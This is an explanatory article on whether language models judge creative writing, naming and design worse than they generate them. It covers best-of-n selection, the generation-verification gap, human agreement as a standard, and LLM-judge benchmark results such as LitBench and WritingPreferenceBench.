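# When a Language Model Judges Worse Than It Generates: Writing, Naming and Design

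## What does it mean to judge worse than one generates?

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing which piece is likely to come next. It can also evaluate text, for example by picking the better of two essays or giving an essay a mark out of ten. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. They use judges to compare AI systems, label data and provide feedback that newer models learn from.

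Some tasks have an answer key against which anyone can check both the text and the verdict on it, but writing a short story, naming a shop and laying out a poster do not. Quality in these taste-laden tasks depends on what people prefer. People often assume that judging such work is easier than producing it, since many people can recognise a good novel and very few can write one. Whether this is also true of language models is unsettled, partly because "the model judges worse than it writes" can mean at least three different things.

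### Ten names for a bakery

Suppose a baker asks a model to name a new shop, and the model generates ten names. The baker then asks the same model to judge the names and pick the best one. This is an example of best-of-n, with n equal to ten. In best-of-n, a model generates n outputs for one prompt, and the output the judge ranks highest is kept.

The judge can choose a name in two ways. In pointwise judging, it scores each name alone, and the highest score wins. In pairwise judging, it chooses between two names at a time, and the name with the most wins is selected. Ten names make 45 pairs. The judge can be the model that wrote the names, another language model, or a reward model, which engineers train on human preferences to output a score. In self-critique, the model comments on a name, for example that it is hard to spell over the telephone, and then revises it. Unlike selection, this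 can produce a name that wasn't already on the list.

None of this tells the baker whether the pick was any good. For that one needs a reference standard: human ratings, expert choices or the behaviour of an audience. Let a hundred local customers rate every name from 0 to 10, and let their average be the standard. (Customers disagree with each other, so even this standard depends on whom one asks.)

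### Three claims

The selection claim is that a model's own pick is no better than a random one. If the model picked names for a thousand bakeries, and someone else picked names for the same bakeries at random, customers would like the two sets equally well.

The level claim is that a model's writing matches a higher level of human skill than its judging does. Testing this takes two comparisons with people. In the first, customers rank a mix of names written by the model, amateurs and professionals. In the second, the model, the amateurs and the professionals choose names from the same list, and customers rank their choices. The claim holds if customers rank the model's names about as high as the professionals' names, but its choices only about as high as the amateurs' choices.

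The agreement claim is that a model's verdicts match people's less closely than people's match one another. The claim doesn't concern the model's own writing, so it can be tested on names from any source.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. An amateur's choice may still be better than a random draw, so the level claim can be true and the selection claim false. The agreement claim can also be true while the selection claim is false. Suppose that quality and the judge's scores together follow a bell curve, and that their correlation among names for the same bakery (the within-prompt correlation) is only 0.2. The best of ten names then lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the judge's pick about 0.2 × 1.54 = 0.31 standard deviations above it. A judge most people would call poor thus delivers a fifth of the gain a perfect judge would. Conversely,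 if customers' verdicts are close to noise, a model can agree with customers as well as they agree with each other and still choose no better than a random draw.

### Putting writing and judging on one scale

Writing and judging are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. Researchers measure the quality of a model's names by a rating, or by the share of readers who prefer them to some rival. They measure the accuracy of its judging by a correlation, or by the share of pairs on which it agrees with the customers. If a model's names average 6 out of 10 and it gets 70% of pairs right, those figures alone don't show whether it writes better than it judges. Even two accuracy figures can mislead, because guessing gets 50% of pairs right but finds the best of ten names only 10% of the time.

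One way to compare judging with generation is to measure how the judge's selections affect the quality of the writing. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) measured generation by the average quality of a single sample, and judging by the average quality of the judge's pick from N samples. Both figures are in the same units, so one can be subtracted from the other. With N set to two, they also expressed quality as a win rate against the model's ordinary output. Generation then scores 50% by construction, and a perfect judge can reach at most 75%.

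Another reason for this design is that it compares answers to the same question. A judge that scores answers to many questions can look good just by recognising which questions are hard. In the bakery example, suppose a judge gives high marks to names for bakeries and low marks to names for undertakers. If customers do the same, the judge's scores will correlate well with theirs across all the names, even if it can't tell which of ten bakery names is best.

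*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) separates the overall correlation from the within-prompt correlation for this reason, and adds a measure of the decision itself, called recovery:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick)

Each term is a quality rating averaged over many prompts. If a random name is rated 5, the best name 8 and the judge's pick 6.5, recovery is (6.5 − 5)/(8 − 5), or 50%. The precise version of the selection claim is that recovery is zero.

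### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar but more general definition. It defines the generation-verification gap as the increase in average quality from filtering or reweighting a model's outputs by a judge's scores.

In symbols, let f be the model that generates, x a prompt, y an output and u(x, y) the true quality of that output. Write J(f) for the average of u(x, y) over prompts and over the outputs f produces for them. A judge g now scores every output, and a rule w turns each score into a weight. The rule may be a filter, with weight 1 for scores at or above some threshold and 0 for the rest, or it may rise smoothly with the score. Write f[w, g] for the reweighted model, in which the probability of y is proportional to its old probability times its weight. Then:

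gap(f, g) = J(f[w, g]) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, this is the model's gap on its own work.

Suppose the customers rate the ten names 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, for an average of 5. Three judges each keep three names.

| Customers' ratings of the names kept | New average | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | 6 | +1 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 4 | −1 |

The judge in the middle row kept the best name on the list but still has a gap of zero, because it also kept the worst one. If all ten names are equally good, the gap is zero however good the judge is, because no selection can help. This is why Song and colleagues list variation in quality among a model's outputs as a precondition for improvement. A gap of zero counts against the judge only if a better judge could have achieved a positive gap with the same ten names.

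They also define a relative gap, which divides the rise for each prompt by the room left at the top of the scale. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and the absolute gap would make its judge look useless. In the top row of the table the relative gap is 1/(10 − 5), or 0.2. (Recovery divides by something smaller, the gain from the best name actually on the list.)

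Song and colleagues measured the gap on tasks with answer keys, using models from 2024 and earlier, and found that it varied with the task and the size of the model. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9% unaided, and filtering added 17 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing on sudoku because they could not check the solutions well enough, even though sudoku is easier to check than to solve.

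Other researchers use the term more loosely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, apply it to any setting where correct solutions are hard to generate and easy to verify, with mathematics as the main example. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, reasonably object that people speak of "the" gap across very different settings, and they distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. The definition matters here because this looks like a clear gap on facts, where Song and colleagues found almost none.

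The two findings can both be true because the studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the models ready-made true and false statements to accept or reject. Song and colleagues tested whether a model's verdicts could improve the pool of its own answers, and a model's own wrong answers may be the hardest for it to reject.

The formula takes true quality, u, as given, but in a task that depends on taste, someone has to supply it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) applied the definition to short fiction and reported a positive gap when models selected among their own stories. It used the verdicts of another language model, GPT-5.2, as u, so the result doesn't establish whether human readers would see the same gap.

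### The Generative AI Paradox

The level claim has a different origin. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why models could produce work that would challenge experts, yet make errors of understanding that would be surprising even in a non-expert. They hypothesized that because models learn directly to reproduce expert-like outputs, they acquire an ability to generate that does not depend on understanding those outputs. In people, understanding almost always comes first. On this view, a model that has seen thousands of shop names might write a good one without being able to tell that it is good or why.

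The formal version is explicitly relative to humans. Let g now stand for performance at generating and u for performance at understanding, on a task t:

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here ε is some reasonably large margin. In words, a person who generates as well as the model will understand considerably better than it does. The model's understanding score need not be lower than its generation score. In the image experiments, the models generated less accurately than they chose, and West and colleagues still counted the result in favour of the hypothesis. They had measured people choosing more accurately than the models did, and they assumed, without testing it, that the average person draws worse than an image generator.

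"The Generative AI Paradox" tested understanding in two ways. The selective test asked a model to choose the right response from a set of candidates, and the interrogative test asked it questions about something it had just generated. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was better than people at generating responses but worse at choosing the right one. Both models showed this pattern on 7 of those datasets. Scores on the selective test depended heavily on how difficult the wrong options were. When GPT-4 chose among summaries of news articles, it scored 100% if the wrong options were far off the topic and 19% if they were subtly wrong.

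Those scores are historical, since both models are several generations old. The study design also has limits that testing newer models would not fix. Most of the tasks had a correct response, so they tested comprehension more than taste. For the interrogative test, West and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly. A follow-up, *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), describes GPT-4 answering a question correctly and then marking the same answer wrong. This is a striking inconsistency, but without a human comparison it is not evidence for or against the level claim.

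*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that models that do better on a task also tend to judge answers to it better, with correlations across models of 0.71 to 0.90 on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. But these correlations compare models with each other, and *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) points out that models can rank similarly on both abilities even if the two do not match within any single model. For example, every model could judge worse than it writes, even if the better writers were also the better judges.

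Testing whether a model judges worse than it writes on a task that depends on taste requires comparing both abilities with people's. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for writing in *oogiri*, a Japanese game of improvised comic replies. People rated jokes by models and by humans, and the models placed between the low and middle human tiers. The same models' ratings of funniness correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. To compare that with human judging, we would need to know how well one person's ratings correlate with everyone else's, and for jokes that correlation might not be high either.

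### People as the yardstick for agreement

The agreement claim depends entirely on the same missing figure, how often a typical rater agrees with the majority. A judge that agrees with the majority of raters 70% of the time is poor if a typical rater does so 90% of the time, and excellent if a typical rater does so 65% of the time.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this into a procedure. The test leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters. The model passes if, after a small allowance for being cheaper, it has a statistically significant advantage over at least half of the human raters.

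Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the idea to datasets in which different people rate different items. Their test replaces one human rating per item with the model's and checks that the panel's disagreement grows by no more than a set margin, by default a tenth. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. The datasets include objective tasks as well as subjective ones, so the results don't measure taste alone. A failure also doesn't establish that a judge is inadequate, because the test puts the burden of proof on the model, and an adequate judge can fail when there are too few items. Still, these mixed results make it hard to assert or deny the agreement claim about language models in general.

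Whether a model appears to judge worse than people can depend on what its scores are compared with. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied model judges of answers in Indian languages. On one criterion, individual human raters correlated with each other at 0.474, while the judges correlated with individual raters at 0.418, which is somewhat worse. The same judges correlated with the average of three raters at 0.519, which makes them appear better than people. But averaging cancels out the raters' individual quirks, so it gives the judges an easier target than any rater faced.

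### Sums, tests and stories

That criterion was whether an answer met verifiable constraints, and the judges reached 88% of the agreement between people on it. They reached 58% and 66% on two criteria that Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective.

The amount of work that checking takes only partly explains such differences. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as doing the addition, that good test cases make a program quick to check, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. A bakery name takes a second to judge, but it doesn't meet another of Wei's conditions, that everyone agrees what a good solution is. The sum and the program do meet it, since two people who redo the addition carefully will get the same total, and two who run the same tests will see the same failures.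 Two careful readers of a story may disagree more at the end than they did at the start, even if neither has made a mistake. This matters for plans to oversee AI that rely on checking being easier than producing. A judge with more time or ability can catch an error in the addition, but cannot supply a standard for the story when the readers themselves do not agree on one.

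## Whose taste counts as the standard?

The baker could choose a name by hiring a branding consultant, polling customers, putting up a different sign each week and counting who walks in, or picking a personal favourite. Researchers who test judges on tasks that depend on taste have the same options. Their reference standard can be the choices of experts, the ratings of general readers, the behaviour of an audience or the preference of an individual user. The choice matters because these standards often disagree. For example, experts and general readers have given opposite answers about whether people or models write better, even when judging the same texts.

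### Experts and general readers

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain why studies comparing human and AI writing disagreed. Average readers had preferred the AI text in two earlier studies, in one case over canonical authors such as Shakespeare, but literary experts had preferred the work of professional writers in two others. Marco and colleagues modelled the preferences of 101 readers separately, using 17 measurable features of stories, and found two clusters. One, mainly non-experts, gave weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mainly experts, gave weight to thematic development, rhetorical variety and shifts in sentiment. However, none of the five datasets included both lay readers and experts, so the clusters may partly reflect the different stories and rating forms that each group received.

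Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided this problem by showing both groups the same pairs. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all studying for or holding a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). The writers wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by the author and a description of what the excerpt should contain.

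The same 28 writers then served as expert readers, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. The writers never judged their own work. Readers judged which excerpt in each pair was better written and which was closer to the author's style, without knowing which came from a model. In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

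| Readers | Question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Writers | Quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI excerpts. The ratios make preferences look stronger than they are, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, those odds are 58 to 42 and 42 to 58, and their ratio is (58/42)², or about 1.9. By the same calculation, the 0.13 in the table means that writers chose the prompted AI's excerpt about 27% of the time when asked about quality. General readers preferred it, choosing it about 57% of the time.

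After fine-tuning, the writers preferred the AI text too, but less strongly than the general readers did. On quality, the writers now chose it 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The writers may have changed their preference partly because they had been reacting to a recognisable machine style. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the more confidently the detector flagged an excerpt, the less often the writers chose it. This pattern was much weaker among general readers.

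*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, adds the readers' reasons. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from prompts, but preferred the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI text under both conditions. The 82.7% comes from majority votes among three experts. Such votes amplify individual preferences, so the figure is consistent with the lower individual one above. The experts were the same 28 writers, so this isn't an independent replication.

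Lay judges mostly explained their choices by flow, organisation and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. When 21 of the writers later learned which excerpts they had chosen, many lost confidence that they could tell good AI writing from human writing. So even experts' standards can shift when they learn what they chose.

### How much readers agree with each other

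The two groups also differed in how well their members agreed among themselves. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no more than chance. Suppose two customers look at 100 pairs of bakery names and choose the same name in 70 of them. If each picks the shorter name half the time, they would agree on 50 pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.4. If each instead picks the shorter name 80% of the time, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the pairs by chance, and the same 70 matches yield a kappa of only 0.06.

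Chakrabarty and colleagues used a version of kappa for more than two raters. For the prompted excerpts, kappa among the writers was 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality, while among general readers it was 0.10 on style and 0.08 on quality. A kappa of 0.08 means two general readers agreed on the better excerpt about 54 or 55 times in 100.

General readers do share a taste, though it is faint in any one person. Their lean towards the AI text was clear in the average and far too consistent to be luck. (In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.) Three expert writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two readers, we can estimate how well one panel's average would correlate with that of another panel like it. On quality, the estimate is about 0.68 for three experts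 and 0.63 for 20 general readers. The general standard differs from the expert one but is almost as repeatable with enough people, so we can't choose the experts' standard on the grounds that general readers have none.

### Professionals who disagree

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to compare 600 pairs of mobile app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.25. Agreement reached 72% on screens with forms, but was only 54% to 57% on login flows, media players and camera screens.

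Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some wanted calm screens with few options, and others wanted more information in view. They also disagreed about light and dark themes, decorative pictures, and whether one button should dominate. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on 20 times as many choices pooled from everyone. The disagreements therefore came at least partly from stable differences in taste, not just from carelessness.

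For cartoon captions, an expert's taste can conflict with a crowd's. In *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, the public submits captions, editors select finalists, and a large audience rates the entries. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tested one professional captionist. In a task built from the finalists, the captionist chose the better of two captions every time. When one caption was from the crowd's top ten and the other ranked around 1,000th, the captionist agreed with the crowd 60% of the time. When one ranked in the thirties and the other just above 300th, they agreed 40% of the time.

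Vural and colleagues think this is because experts value originality and craft, while the crowd favours what is widely accessible. They may be right, but the evidence comes from one person, the round scores suggest a short test, and someone immersed in the contest may have remembered the finalists. The non-experts didn't reproduce the crowd's ranking well either, scoring 55% on the easier of the two crowd tasks and 52% on the harder. So part of the gap may be between any single person and an average over very many people, rather than between experts and the public.

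### What people click

Measuring audience behaviour seems to avoid these arguments, because it records what people do rather than what they say. The most studied example comes from the news site Upworthy, which showed visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015 and counted the clicks. In one test, a headline that described Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to fracking in New York drew 34 clicks from 2,734 views. A plainer headline about saving the state's water supply drew 15 clicks from 2,675 views.

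Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, showed students pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which headline they found more attractive. The students chose the more clicked headline 45.2% of the time in one survey and 51.6% in another, so they did not do much better than chance in either. Ye and colleagues report that neither figure differs significantly from the 50% expected from guessing. This is odd for the first figure, which is based on thousands of answers, and the students in that survey may have slightly preferred the less clicked headlines.

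One reason is that clicks are rare. A headline that doubles the click rate from 1% to 2% changes what one visitor in a hundred does, and no student can detect that from their own reaction. The students were also reading the headlines about a decade later and may not have resembled Upworthy's audience.

Still, the differences are real even though people fail to spot the winner, and the text alone carries much of the information needed to predict them. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) found that one small model was right on 53.7% of pairs when they simply asked it, and on 86.5% after they trained it on the clicks.

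Click records also have faults. *TEA-Time* (2026) describes an audit which found that, for a time, a caching error served visitors one headline after another instead of choosing at random for each visitor. The archive's maintainers estimate that this affected about 22% of the tests. Jung and An dropped the affected months, while Ye and colleagues used the whole period. The fault is too small to explain the students' scores, because students who were good at the task would have beaten chance easily even if a fifth of the labels were random. A more serious objection is that clicks don't measure liking. A reader can click a headline, regret it and think less of the site, and the click still counts as a success.

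### The individual user

If a judge is meant to help one person, the natural standard is that person's taste. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) examined 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people submit a request, see answers from two models and vote for one. They kept requests that called for creativity or everyday help rather than technical accuracy. Users picked a winner in 79% of cases, but two annotators who reviewed 50 of the comparisons considered both answers acceptable in about 92% of them.

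Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o guess what might lead someone to prefer each answer. They sorted these guesses into two clusters to see whether reasons for preferring the winners would separate from reasons for preferring the losers. The clusters showed essentially no match with that split. Some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity, so the same quality helped some answers and hurt others.

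They conclude that people have no unified preferences on such requests, but their test doesn't support a claim that strong. The reasons were a model's guesses, and automatic clustering may well have grouped them by subject instead of by success. The best reward model they tested predicted users' choices about 69% of the time without knowing anything about the user, so some preferences must be common. The study does support the conclusion that a single ranking of answers will be wrong for many of the people it is supposed to serve.

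### How much of a preference can people put into words?

The choice of standard also affects what one can tell a judge. A baker who wants short, warm names can write that in the prompt. Many preferences are harder to express, and Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much gets lost. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments from seven fields, including fiction, humour, journalism and mathematics. These were judgments that people had already made in the ordinary course of things, such as prizes, acceptances by editors and upvotes. Spangher and colleagues divide a preference as follows:

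preference = verifiable part + articulable part + tacit part + noise and personal taste

The verifiable part is what a program can check, such as whether a story's paragraphs follow a certain pattern. The articulable part is what written criteria add, such as whether the story's rhythm holds when read aloud. A language model scores the texts on these criteria. To estimate the tacit part, Spangher and colleagues trained a model directly on the texts and the human verdicts, and measured how much better it predicted the verdicts than the programs and criteria did together.

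The comparison is fair only if the list of criteria is good and the trained model doesn't rely on cues that predict popularity without reflecting quality, such as the time of posting. Spangher and colleagues therefore used four automatic methods to find criteria, refined the wording, and estimated the value of the criteria they had missed from how often each new round found new ones. They also looked for misleading cues and removed or corrected for them.

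In pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, one upvoted and one passed over by readers, the programs and criteria scored the upvoted story higher 66.5% of the time. The trained model did so 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the trained model's accuracy marks the limit of what was predictable, the programs and criteria captured (66.5 − 50)/(79.2 − 50), or 57%, of it.

By this measure, people's preferences were at least 85% articulable in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61% to 85% articulable in fiction, humour and academic peer review. Preferences for jokes, measured by Reddit upvotes, were about 85% articulable, which was higher than Spangher and colleagues had expected.

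Selections by editors and juries were the easiest to put into words and popular votes the hardest, contrary to the common view that expert taste is mysterious. For fiction, written criteria captured everything predictable about which stories made curated best-of lists. Across 28 tasks, written criteria tended to miss a larger share of what was predictable when more people took part in each judgment, with a correlation of 0.46. The experts' selections were often also the least predictable overall, so criteria that captured most of what was predictable sometimes still explained little about what the experts chose.

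The missing part affects which text is chosen. Spangher and colleagues had both models choose from groups of human-written texts, and the fully trained model matched people's choice more often in 13 of 16 tasks. For upvoted stories, its advantage was 6 percentage points. Among model-generated stories, the criteria-based model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the fully trained model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. No readers rated the generated stories, so we don't know which model's choices people would have preferred.

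Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. Their "tacit part" is whatever one trained model learned that their criteria missed. No editor or novelist wrote criteria for the study, and a good one might have captured some of what was missed. Except in peer review, the researchers also lacked the data to separate preferences that voters share from differences between individual voters.

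### The ceiling on a judge's score

Disagreement between people limits the accuracy of any judge that gives everyone the same verdict. When 75% of designers prefer the first of two screens, the judge's best choice is that screen, but it will still be wrong for the other 25%.

The designers' 62.4% agreement with each other limits how often any judge can match their choices. If they split 75 to 25 on every pair, two designers would agree 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time, and the best possible judge would match them 75% of the time. If they were instead unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, they would still agree about 62.4% of the time, but the best possible judge would match them only 62.4% of the time. The true ceiling is somewhere between 62.4% and 75%. The same reasoning puts the ceiling for general readers on writing quality at roughly 55% to 65%,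 so a judge that matches them 60% of the time may have little room to improve.

A judge can exceed such a ceiling if it knows whose preference it is predicting, as the personalised design models did. Testing a judge against the average of many people also raises its score, as it did in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, but does not serve people in the minority any better.

A respectable score against one group is also weak evidence of how a judge would score against another. In the first round of the writing study, a judge that always picked the AI excerpt would have agreed with general readers on quality about 57% of the time, which is within the range of the best possible judge. It would have agreed with the writers about 27% of the time. A similar gap appeared when Vural and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on the cartoon captions. On the easier crowd task, o3 matched the crowd's ranking 69%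 of the time, compared with 60% for the captionist, but it scored 63% on the finalist pairs, all of which the captionist got right.

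## How well do language models judge writing?

In one large test, the best judge picked the story that readers preferred in 73% of pairs. In another, 14 judges picked the preferred text in 54% of pairs on average, when guessing would get 50%. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, judged in both tests and did far worse in the second, so the choice of judges can't fully explain the gap. The tests also differed in which texts they compared, whose preferences they used as the standard, and what instructions they gave the judges.

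### Stories from Reddit

The higher figure comes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026). They used a Reddit forum where one person posts a premise, others reply with short stories, and readers vote. They built 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, each pair based on the same premise, and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. The stories averaged 550 words.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and the two totals in a pair had to differ by at least 25%. The winner was always the later post, so it could not have won by being visible for longer. Longer stories had won 65% of the time, so the researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. They could not remove the advantage of a popular author or a good joke.

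Ten models judged every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour a text for its position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 73.1%. Four others, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 70% or 71%, while two small open models scored 58% and 60%. A simple weighted sum of 32 automatically discovered features, such as whether the protagonist reflects on their feelings, scored 61%, though it had the advantage of training on these pairs.

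Fein and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, and these reached 78%. Spangher and colleagues' trained model reached 79.2% on similar Reddit pairs, so the high 70s may be close to the best accuracy possible when predicting upvotes from the text alone. If so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.1% was just over four fifths of the way from chance (50%) to the 78% limit.

Some of that may be knowledge of Reddit rather than of writing. Fein and colleagues tried six prompts, three of which asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes, and kept whichever prompt worked best for each family of models.

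When reward models learned to write out their reasons before choosing, their accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Fein and colleagues think that reasoning adds noise when the question is about narrative quality. The reasons may also have been poor, since the models learned to write them from GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% as a judge.

The results were weaker for AI-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 of the premises, ranked the stories with their best reward model, and asked 46 crowd-workers to compare the top story with the bottom one. The workers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The *LitBench* preprint (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance in this experiment.

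Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56.4% is better than it looks, because even the best judge could match individual general readers only about 55% to 65% of the time. That limit doesn't fully explain the low score, since the reward model did better in the same experiment, but with only 40 premises neither model's score is precise.

### Texts without obvious errors

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that judges do well on many tests by spotting errors, so they built WritingPreferenceBench to remove that advantage. Twenty models responded to requests for 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fairy tales to cover letters and meeting minutes. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had bad grammar, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the request.

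Trained annotators then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. Ying and colleagues kept a pair if the scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

The 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, but individual scores varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7% in English and 62.7% in Chinese, and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and 62.5%. With this many pairs, random guessing would score within a few points of 50%, so these two judges' preferences partly match the annotators'. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, which is also very unlikely to be luck, so it fairly consistently preferred the texts that the annotators liked less.

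Seven reward models averaged 58.2%. That average is unreliable for two reasons. One model was built to score mathematics, and two models from different developers have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

The best reward model, which reasons before it scores, reached 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste may require intermediate reasoning, the opposite of what Fein and colleagues found. But one model's high score doesn't establish that reasoning was the cause, since two other reward models that reason before scoring reached only 56.8% and 62.5%, and reasoning gave the prompted judges no consistent advantage.

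Accuracy also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poetry pairs and 35% of English script pairs, and o3 on 72% and 22%. Judging from the percentages, there were only 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so two or three verdicts can move a score by about ten points. Even so, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on scripts, and three got only 4 of the 23 pairs right.

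Differences in instructions may explain some of this. The annotators had separate criteria for each genre, which for scripts included stage directions, sound effects and props. The judges were told to choose based on creativity, style and emotional resonance. A judge that picked the script with the better dialogue could have followed its instructions well and still been marked wrong.

The winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. Judges often favour longer texts, so the difference should have made the test easier, which makes the low scores more surprising.

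### A judge that gave AI stories full marks

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used pointwise scores instead of pairwise tests, which force a judge to choose between texts. Pointwise scores also show how highly the judge rates each kind of text. The researchers randomly sampled 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and had five models write 20 stories each: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open Meta model about a year older than most of the models that wrote the stories.

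The judge and 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, without knowing who or what had written them. The judge scored each dimension in a separate query, so that a high mark for fluency, for example, wouldn't influence its mark for originality. Five of the dimensions illustrate the pattern:

| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
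|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The readers rated the two sets similarly. The difference was statistically significant only for elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story full marks, so those scores can't help anyone choose between the AI stories.

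The judge's preference for AI stories was partly an exaggeration of the readers' own. The readers' average scores also favoured the AI stories on 10 of the 11 dimensions, though most of these differences could be due to chance. For novelty, the judge's gap was 0.70 points and the readers' was 0.15. For creativity, the judge's gap of 0.10 was no larger than the readers' 0.11, but the judge gave human stories 4.90, which left little room to score AI stories higher. The judge and the readers favoured opposite sides only on surprise.

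Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model. The judge favoured machine-written text in general, which doesn't show whether models favour their own text in particular.

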